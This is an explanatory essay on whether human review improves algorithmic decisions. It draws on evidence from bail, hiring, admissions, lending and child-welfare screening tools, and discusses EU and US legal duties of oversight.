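*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that the tool had some influence on the judge's decisions, in both directions. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. These shifts cancelled out, so the overall share of people facing cash bail stayed at about 25%.

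### Counting errors that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or demand cash from someone who would not have committed one. The records show only errors of the first kind, but random assignment lets researchers work out how much the second kind changed, as Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes show.

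| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Let s be the share of people who would commit no crime if they got a signature bond. Nobody knows s, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance divided them. The share of people who faced cash bail unnecessarily is then:

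Without the PSA: s − 52.4%
With the PSA: s − 53.1%

Subtracting one from the other cancels s and leaves a fall of 0.7 points. Errors of the first kind fell by 1.1 points, so total errors fell by just under 2 points. With so few cases, chance could easily produce a difference of several points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method on slightly updated data and found no significant change in accuracy overall or among white people, non-white people, women or men.

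A weakness of this scoring method is that it treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if that person would also offend after paying bail.

### What the tool would have done alone

The researchers can also put bounds on how well the tool would have performed without a judge. In the group without the printout, the judge gave 195 people a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail, and demanded cash from 89 people when it recommended a signature bond. Whenever the two agreed, they were right or wrong together, so their performance can differ only in these 284 cases.

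Suppose, as an invented example, that 65 of the 195 went on to commit a crime and 130 did not. The tool would have demanded cash unnecessarily from those 130. It would have spared some of the 89 an unnecessary bail, but nobody knows how many of them would have stayed out of trouble. Even if all 89 would have, the tool would have imposed 41 more unnecessary bails than the judge. Depending on those 89 people, the tool could have made anywhere from 24 fewer errors in total than the judge to 154 more.

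In the real data, using the tool alone would also have led to unnecessary demands for cash more often than the judge's decisions did, although the difference was not significant among white people or women when the outcome was a missed hearing or any new crime. The problem was especially marked for non-white people, for whom the tool's total errors were also significantly higher when the outcome was any new crime or a violent one.

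Whether human review looks useful therefore depends on the comparison. The judge prevented unnecessary bail that the tool would have imposed, much of it on non-white people. But the judge did this just as well without seeing the tool's advice.

Some of the tool's harshness comes from the local formula's cut-off. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A more lenient formula using the same scores would have been too harsh less often and too lenient more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model, to decide using the tool's inputs. It too was harsher than the judge, but they used only one prompt, and the model is now old and was given no information about the circumstances of the arrest.

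### Women, men and race in Dane County

The share of people facing cash bail changed differently for women and men. These rates come from Imai and colleagues' counts.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |

The gap between women and men more than doubled, from 5.5 to 12 points, even though the tool doesn't use sex. Raw rates can't show whether this was unfair, because men may have been more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues therefore compared women and men who would have behaved the same way after the same bail decision. The gap still seemed to widen, most clearly among people at risk of committing a violent crime. The judge seemed to become more lenient towards women whatever their risk, so better information about risk doesn't explain the change very well.

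To make that comparison, the researchers had to estimate how each person would have behaved after a different decision. They assumed the judge had no useful information beyond their own data, which is doubtful because the judge also read the police account and heard from lawyers. The results stayed much the same when they relaxed this assumption, but the estimates for women became very uncertain.

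They tested for an effect on the racial gap only among men, because there were too few women, and found none that was significant. The largest change in the raw counts, however, was among non-white women, whom this test excluded. Without the PSA, 17 of 81 faced cash bail, compared with 6 of 73 with it, while the rate for white women hardly changed. Counts this small may well be misleading, especially when selected after the results are known.

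### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial. The tool again moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. The trial found no significant change in new crimes, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. The summary gives no result for gender, so the wider gap in the early data remains unconfirmed.

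Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores did not separate people well, because people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail also seems to have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would offend or miss court under one bail decision but not under another. If that is right, even perfect advice could have prevented only a little crime, and the lack of an effect on crime is weak evidence of how well the judge used the advice.

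The design may also have hidden part of the tool's influence, because the same judge handled cases with and without the printout and may have applied the tool's logic to cases without it. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later decisions and found no sign that they did, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

### Who applies for a job, and how evaluators score them

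In hiring, an algorithm can change the result before anyone reads an application. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) used two field experiments in the technology sector, where most workers are men, to separate this effect from the algorithm's effect on evaluators. In some cases, using AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants.

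Part of the change came from the applicants. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023), women were less likely than men to complete an application, and using AI narrowed the gap. A survey suggested that women expected less bias from an AI than from human evaluators.

The rest came from the evaluators, who otherwise rated women lower than men. The gap closed when they saw each applicant's AI score.

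To see how the two effects combine, suppose that 200 women and 400 men start an application, 240 of the men finish it, and evaluators put 36 of those men in the top group.

| | Women who finish | Share of them rated top | Women in the top group | Women's share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 10% | 10 | 22% |
| AI changes only who applies | 120 | 10% | 12 | 25% |
| AI changes only the scoring | 100 | 15% | 15 | 29% |
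| AI changes both | 120 | 15% | 18 | 33% |

An employer who looked only at the final share would not know which effect was responsible, and one could outlast the other. The effect on applicants depends on what women believe about AI, and could fade if they read about biased hiring software or learn that a person will make the final choice. The effect on evaluators depends on whether they keep taking the scores seriously.

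These evaluators were biased without AI, so the scores could correct that bias, whereas Wilson and colleagues' volunteers showed no significant racial preference without AI. Avery and colleagues also calculate that the AI would have to be substantially biased against women before using it left fewer of them among the top applicants than using no AI. That conclusion depends on how biased the evaluators were without AI. If an employer's evaluators were fairer, a smaller bias in the AI would be enough to reduce the number of women. The experiments also measured who came out as a top applicant, not who was hired.

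A newer field experiment on interviews points the same way. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) report that human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

A reviewer might also protect people from an algorithm's arbitrary errors. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person, so an applicant's score may depend on which model the college happened to choose. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* tests whether that choice affects who gets in.

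The experiment took place at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers trained one model on the previous year's applications and another on the previous two years'. Both predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. This avoided the ethical problem of deliberately attaching a worse model's score to some applications.

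The two models' scores differed for 73% of applicants, or 14,305 people. Among them, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. This difference of 0.4 percentage points was not statistically significant. It also did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, though we would expect it to if officers were following the scores.

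The researchers say the data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. Only 4% of applicants get in, so an extra point would raise someone's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out heavy reliance on the scores, but not a modest advantage for applicants who happened to get favourable scores.

The admissions officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them as a rough guide and disregarded small differences. The university encouraged the second approach by presenting the scores as a way to direct attention and never as a cut-off. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters. In a separate trial of student advising at Georgia State University, which the paper cites, about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have.

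The result doesn't show that the officers would correct a bias shared by both models, such as one inherited from the university's past decisions. Neither comparing the two scores nor looking at the admission rates would reveal this, because every file came with a score from one of the two models.

The models' scores differed somewhat between groups. The model trained on two years of data scored applicants from under-represented minorities about half a point higher on average. When reviewers saw the higher of the two scores, these applicants' chance of admission rose by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for everyone else. This difference could easily be due to chance, as could the differences by sex and by whether an applicant's parents had gone to college.

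### Which gaps changed, and which changes were too small to see

Women gained relative to men in both the recruitment experiments and the early Dane County data, but from opposite starting points. In recruitment, evaluators had rated women lower, and the scores removed the gap. In Dane County, women already faced cash bail less often than men, and the gap grew. An employer or court that checked only whether women gained would count both results as successes, even though treatment became more equal in recruitment and less equal in Dane County. The wider gap in Dane County could still be justified if the women posed less risk than the judge had thought.

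On race, neither the Dane County trial nor the admissions experiment found a significant change, but neither could have detected a moderate one. Among men in Dane County, the racial gap in cash bail fell from about 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. Given the number of cases, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 8. The early data are therefore compatible with the tool having eliminated the gap or more than doubled it. The full trial had more cases, but Griffin and colleagues don't report in their summary how small a change it could have detected.

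The admissions experiment was ten times as large as the early Dane County sample, but its estimate of the difference between groups was still imprecise. The effect of a higher score could have been anywhere from about 1 point smaller to nearly 4 points larger for under-represented minorities than for other applicants.

A change in the gap between two groups is hard to detect because researchers must compare four sets of cases (each group with and without advice), and each set adds random error. With groups of equal size, detecting a change in the gap takes about four times as many cases as detecting an equally large change in the overall rate. A trial like Dane County's would need roughly 15,000 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change in the racial gap among them, but the early data included 1,491. Observational studies of judges and child-welfare screeners can draw on far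 more decisions, but they lack random assignment.

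## Records of deployed systems in recruitment, lending, courts and child protection

Records of systems in daily use cover tens of thousands of decisions by people doing their ordinary jobs. In most of these systems nobody assigned the algorithm's advice at random, so decisions made with and without it may differ for other reasons. Such records raise three main difficulties:

- Selection into use: people choose when to consult an algorithm, and the cases where they do may differ from the rest.
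- Missing outcomes: as in the randomised trials, nobody sees what would have followed a different decision.
- Unobserved information: the person who decided may have known something that the researchers' data leave out, such as how frightened a caller sounded.

### Recruiters in Denmark

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex recruiters handled over 27 months. For every job, the recommender listed 100 candidates. In 37,070 jobs, the recruiter looked at the list and could then search the CV database for more people. In the other 21,695, the recruiter skipped the list and searched the database instead. The table gives the selection-rate ratio, here the women's rate divided by the men's.

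| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone (skipped the list) | 0.813 |
| Recruiter with AI (looked at the list) | 0.854 |
| – candidates contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates found in the later search | 0.876 |

The "AI alone" row is hypothetical. Jobindex does not contact people automatically, so Kaya and Bogers took as many candidates from the top of each list as the recruiter had contacted.

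Recruiters who looked at the list came closest to equal rates, 0.041 above those who skipped it. The paper's text gives this difference as 0.063, which is the figure for the later search alone. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together are more than the sum of their parts, and that seeing the recommendations somehow improves the search that follows.

Most of that 0.041 could be because the recruiters who used the list had jobs for which it was easier to find women. Recruiters decided job by job whether to look at the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters looked, against 0.699 in all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they didn't. The algorithm ranked candidates in the same way whether or not anyone looked, so the difference of about 0.03 between the two groups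 of jobs must come from the jobs and the people suited to them.

Comparing the AI and the recruiters on the same jobs avoids this problem. On jobs where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the AI's top candidates to 0.791 for the people they contacted from the list, and to 0.854 when their own searches are included. Random choice can't explain the first increase, because picking names from the list at random would have given a ratio of about 0.66.

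It is less clear how the recruiters did it, since Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, gender and dates of birth. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be aiming, consciously or not, for a diverse shortlist. That is hard without knowing candidates' gender, although a CV can contain hints. The algorithm may also have learned from data collected when recruiters still saw names and photos. In that case, recruiters who now read CVs without them would correct some of the old bias without trying.

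### What the Danish ratios measure

Kaya and Bogers chose a measure that can compare equally qualified women and men, but their main figures compare everyone with a CV online. If many vacancies are for electricians, a fair recruiter will contact more men. A ratio closer to 1 is therefore not always an improvement.

Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios within 87 job categories, and recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in 85% of them. Recruiters contacted women with electricians' CVs 0.59 times as often as men with electricians' CVs, but contacted women in executive management 1.39 times as often as men. The mix of jobs therefore doesn't account for the whole disparity. But people in the same category can differ in qualifications, and the paper doesn't report whether looking at the AI's list made a difference within categories.

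Jobs with a more balanced set of contacts did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, which are the only measure of quality that Jobindex has. The correlation was 0.07, a very slight tendency towards more positive replies.

In the jobs where recruiters looked at the list, their choices also became more balanced over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters were learning the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's top candidates became more balanced too, by about 0.002 a month, although Jobindex never retrained the model. A change in who had a CV online probably explains part of the trend.

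Companies make the final choice, so a balanced set of contacts could still lead to an unbalanced set of hires. Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) studied diversity in hiring at a large company with many sites. Their paper, *After the algorithms*, introduces the term "meta-algorithmic judgment" for how recruiting managers decide once algorithms are part of the process.

### Lending and the loans nobody made

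A lender can observe repayment only on the loans it makes. Suppose a bank's model rejects 100 applicants, a loan officer overrides 10 of these rejections, and 9 of the 10 borrowers repay. The officer may be good at identifying applicants who will repay, but if the other 90 would have repaid at the same rate, the officer picked no better than chance, and the model was rejecting people it should have accepted.

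Comparing officers can recover some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the bank deals out files at random, and a more lenient officer overrides 30 rejections in every 100. Suppose also that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict officer would have approved, plus 20 more. Subtracting one officer's results from the other's shows how those extra borrowers did. These figures are invented:

| | Strict officer: loans (repaid) | Lenient officer: loans (repaid) | Extra loans (repaid) |
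|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 (9) | 30 (24) | 20 (15, or 75%) |
| Group B | 10 (9) | 30 (28) | 20 (19, or 95%) |

The strict officer overrode the same number of rejections in each group, and borrowers in both groups repaid equally often. But the extra loans show that the officer held group B to a higher standard, because the people the officer turned away in group B were much safer than those turned away in group A.

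The method gives no information about the 70 people in each group whom neither officer approved. It also fails if the lenient officer uses different criteria instead of a lower threshold, because that officer would then reject some borrowers whom the stricter one would approve.

Courts have the same problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that economists and computer scientists, including Angelova and colleagues (2025), have developed methods for comparing judges with algorithms despite it. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) say that earlier research is limited and mixed on whether algorithms widen racial gaps compared with people deciding alone. They cite Howell and colleagues on lending, and two studies of courts, one by Albright and one by Stevenson and Doleac.

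### Judges who follow the tool and judges who don't

Judges often override risk tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say there is little evidence on when this makes decisions better or worse. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) cite studies that found the tools reduced the number of people in jail much less than supporters had hoped, or not at all. They attribute this largely to differences between judges in how closely they follow the tools.

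Such differences can also create a racial gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where the gap between Black and white defendants grew after judges began to see risk scores. It grew partly because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely.

Suppose judges everywhere demand cash bail from 50% of defendants of each race, and a new tool recommends it for 30% of each. Judges in a mostly white county follow the tool, but judges in a mixed county ignore it.

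| | White defendants | Black defendants | Cash bail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white county (follows the tool) | 900 | 100 | 30% |
| Mixed county (ignores the tool) | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Overall cash bail rate | 37% | 47% | |

A racial gap of almost 10 points appears where there was none, even though the tool and every judge treat the races equally. An audit of individual judges would find nothing wrong. The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment could not have detected this effect because it followed only one judge.

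The rest of the increase in Kentucky arose because judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants. This looks like selective adherence, but the judges may have known something about those defendants that is missing from the data. That explanation fits the differences between counties less well, because they can widen the gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

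Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that, in Albright's study, judges' bail decisions with the tool were more unequal than both their earlier decisions and the tool's own recommendations. At Jobindex, people and the algorithm together had the best ratio, so neither result is a general rule.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

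In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to send an investigator when someone reports that a child may be neglected. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a risk score from 1 to 20 from county records on the family, such as past reports, criminal history and use of public services. The first version predicted whether the county would take the child into foster care within two years if it investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Each prediction produced a score, and workers saw the higher one. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could override this.

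For more than a year, a technical fault sometimes caused the software to read a family's records as zero when they were not, so workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. It would be unethical to give workers wrong scores on purpose in real cases of suspected neglect, so the fault was a rare chance to study how workers respond to them.

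Workers responded to the tool by changing which reports they investigated, though the overall share stayed at about 45%. Among cases that the correct score would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

However, workers did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings support these choices, as they opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

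Human review protected families whose scores were wrongly high less than it protected children whose scores were wrongly low. Workers investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families correctly given the same score, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on Maryland courts that found the reverse. When human error made a sentencing recommendation wrong, judges tended to discount it if it was too harsh, but were more likely to accept it if it was too lenient and the offence was violent. The judges and the hotline workers may both have been guarding against the mistake they feared more, which for a hotline worker is leaving a child in danger.

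Selection into use is not a serious problem here, because workers did not choose which scores would be wrong. But the errors were not quite random. The fault mainly erased records, which lowered the scores of families with a long history. Workers could still see that history in the county's database, had the details of the call, and had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. They could therefore reach the right decision by reading the file, without suspecting that the score was wrong. New staff who have only worked with a score might not do as well.

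The result shows that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes when they have better information than it was given, but not that they correct racial bias. After the tool was introduced, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor significantly worsened the racial disparity.

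### Following the tool alone

Cheng and colleagues considered what would have happened in the same county if nobody had reviewed the scores and the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, which the tool labels "high risk", and nobody else. Between August 2016 and May 2018, that rule would have led to investigations of 71% of reported Black children and 51% of reported white children. Workers using the tool investigated 62% of the Black children and 53% of the white children, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 20.

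The county then sent the researchers corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the whole study with it:

| Children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

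The main finding held, since the gap with workers is still less than half the gap without them. But introducing the tool hardly changed the gap in workers' decisions.

The comparison depends partly on the cut-off of 15, which Cheng and colleagues chose because it would have produced about as many investigations as the workers did. In the corrected data, however, it would lead to investigations of 59% of Black and white children combined, while the workers investigated 47%. A stricter rule covering only the mandatory cases would lead to investigations of 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. The gap would still be 11.7 points, so a different cut-off would probably not reverse the result.

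### How the workers narrowed the gap

It would be natural to conclude that workers noticed when the tool was too harsh on Black families and corrected it. The original counts don't support that. They imply that workers reversed the tool's decisions at these rates:

| Decision by the tool alone | Reversed for Black children | Reversed for white children |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 31% | 35% |
| Don't investigate | 45% | 40% |

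(The paper's text says that workers investigated 29.5% of white children against the tool's advice, but its totals imply 19.5%, the figure behind this table.)

Workers were slightly less likely to overrule the tool's recommendation to investigate when the child was Black than when the child was white, and slightly more likely to investigate a Black child when the tool had not recommended it. The racial gap still shrank because they reversed so many recommendations of both kinds. If they had reversed the same overall shares at random, the override formula given earlier would predict a gap of about 5 points, compared with the workers' actual gap of 9.

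This doesn't prove prejudice. Among the children whom the tool alone would have sent for investigation, 52% of the Black children and 44% of the white children were mandatory cases, in which workers had more reason to let the tool's decision stand. Workers also knew what the caller had said, which the researchers' data do not include. Human review produced a much smaller gap than automation would have, but most of the reduction could have come from workers deciding largely independently of the tool.

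Cheng and colleagues found similar evidence when they observed and interviewed 13 hotline staff in July 2021. Many thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they could afford private ones. They also said it gave too little weight to the allegation itself. In one case the score was 20, the maximum, but the worker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody. Five said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they did not consider race, and one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

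The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the county had changed the tool by then. The interviews explain why staff disagree with scores, but they can't show that any particular reason narrowed the gap.

### Whether the smaller gap cost accuracy

Cheng and colleagues first reported that workers were right 46.5% of the time and the tool alone 51.0%, which suggested a trade-off between equality and accuracy. With the corrected data, workers were right 50.4% of the time and the tool 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

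The measure has more serious problems than the data, because the decision to investigate affects both outcomes used to judge it. The measure counts an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. Only the child protection agency can remove a child, so an investigation makes a removal more likely. A child whose case workers did not investigate may be in just as much danger and never appear in the records.

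Moreover, the workers were looking for immediate dangers, such as a house with no food or a parent on drugs, rather than trying to predict these outcomes. Several said that a new report may have nothing to do with the old one, or may come from a former partner seeking revenge. A worker who correctly judges that a child is safe today can therefore be counted as wrong because a quarrel next month leads to a new report. Given these objections, the outcomes do not show whether human review reduced or improved accuracy.

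### The same workers before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues' comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to run without people. Two of them, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool. The objection doesn't make the comparison wrong, because it estimates what would happen if the county automated the decisions, which some critics fear it might one day do to save money. But it cannot show whether adopting the tool was a good idea, which would require comparing workers who use the tool with workers deciding alone.

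The study used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. After workers began using the tool, the gap fell by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, it fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds.

For those reports, the tool makes an investigation the default and a supervisor must approve any exception. Investigations of high-scoring families became more common overall, so the gap in this part of the system seems to have narrowed mainly because workers had less freedom to leave some of these families uninvestigated. That is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding. Workers who have a free choice may treat two high-risk families unequally. A rule that sends every family with a score of 15 or more to investigation would treat equal scores equally, but it would still produce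 a large gap because Black children have higher scores on average.

The size of the effect is less certain. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show a fall of only 0.7 points, from 7.8 to 7.1. They count children instead of reports, cover a much shorter period and don't adjust for changes in the kinds of report. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly figures, the overall gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly widened again, while the drop among high-scoring reports lasted.

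The county introduced the tool for all workers at once, so which workers chose to use it is not the main concern in this study either. Something else might have changed at the same time, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found no sign that the racial gap was already closing, and any other cause would have to act mostly on families with high scores. They had a better check for removals, because state law requires an investigation of every report of outright abuse, whatever the score. Compared with those reports, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size, though that estimate is only marginally significant.

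They also looked for signs that the smaller gap had harmed children. The share of reports that workers dismissed but that ended in foster care within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. The share that led to an investigation with no confirmed allegation fell by 18% for both groups. Unconfirmed allegations became more common among abuse reports that the tool could not affect, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. These measures miss any harm that nobody discovered, and an investigation can help a family even if it confirms nothing.

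An experiment elsewhere supports the direction of the result but not the explanation. In *Better Together?* (2025), showing workers a risk score reduced racial disparity in investigations of children with low scores, not high ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that only 4% of the children in that system were Black and that its score did not come with a default decision. A low score may have prompted workers there to reconsider an investigation they would otherwise have opened, whereas the default in Allegheny County made it harder to dismiss a family with a high score. The difference matters for Black families because reconsidering low-score cases narrows the gap by reducing investigations of their children, while a default for high scores can narrow it by adding investigations of white children.

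## Legal duties of human review and documented failures

Allegheny County chose for itself how freely hotline workers could depart from a score. In some other settings, the law requires a person to take part in the decision. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but the most specific of them do not apply yet.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In these cases, the person can usually ask for a human to review the decision.

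The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a bank whose officer clicks "confirm" on every rejection could argue that a person decided. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes guidance from European regulators that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even when the lender makes the final decision.

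Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop this change. The Council announced its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on the final text were still to come. The original article therefore still applies.

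### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act goes further than the GDPR because it covers systems that only advise a person. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, public benefits and policing. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
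- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely.

The organisation that uses the system has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

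These oversight duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR: limits on solely automated decisions | May 2018 |
| AI Act: support for staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
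| AI Act: oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring and lending | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act: oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act: oversight of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

A hiring model on the market before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, so some private employers may not have to comply for years.

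The same regulation made it easier to check reviewers for bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer needs such data to count how often reviewers override the system for each group. But the regulation does not require anyone to make these checks.

The duty to enable "awareness" of automation bias is also unclear in what it requires. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider could put a clear warning on the screen, but an employer could still give reviewers only 30 seconds per file. Article 14 also does not mention selective adherence. A warning against relying on the AI too much would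 have been of little use to the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who rarely followed the AI and had preferences of their own.

### Two American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of these laws. A 2020 Washington State law lets state and local agencies use face recognition in some circumstances. It requires high-impact decisions based on the technology to be "subject to meaningful human review" by someone with the authority to change them.

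The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing if they use their own discretion and see a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing and is therefore useless. A defender of the ruling could reply that judges can give a score some weight without letting it decide the sentence. But judges may not be able to tell how much the score influenced them.

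### The case for requiring a person

The most obvious argument for human review is that a person may catch an error or a bias. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, for example, sometimes reached the right decision despite a wrong score. *Better Together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal paper with the same title as the child-protection experiment, adds two arguments that do not depend on reviewers being more accurate than the algorithm.

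Their second argument is about accountability. An algorithm cannot compensate a patient for a wrong diagnosis, and the threat of punishment does not deter it. If a doctor has to confirm the diagnosis, someone has to answer for it. This is a good reason to make a person or an organisation responsible, but a weaker reason to make someone read every file. The law could hold a hospital liable for its software's mistakes whether or not a doctor approved each diagnosis.

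Their third argument is that people can respond to circumstances with empathy. If a student keeps failing exams, a teacher who talks to the student may learn about an undiagnosed learning disability or a sick parent, and can offer extra time or a different kind of assessment. A system that applies one standard to every exam paper would only record another failure. But teachers may be more willing to listen to some students than to others, and then the same discretion produces unequal treatment.

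Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly serves these aims. They criticise how it divides duties between providers and users, and its lack of rules on organisation-wide oversight or on how long oversight should last. They also warn that explanations meant to help overseers can lead them to rely too much on the AI.

### Green's critique

Green, who also ran the pretrial and loan experiments with Chen, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and that no one has shown they can.

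Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial cases, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child protection. Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they override its bad recommendations, and Green cites many studies in which they overrode good recommendations and followed bad ones. Policies that demand "meaningful" oversight usually say that reviewers should also understand the algorithm and consider all the evidence. But explanations of an algorithm can make people trust its wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even after training.

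He also sees a contradiction in asking staff to find the mistakes of an algorithm that their agency bought because it predicts better than they do. Finding them can be harder than making the original prediction.

Green argues that if reviewers can't do this job, a legal duty of review may be worse than useless, because it makes a flawed tool look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. His example is Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion" for human advisers.

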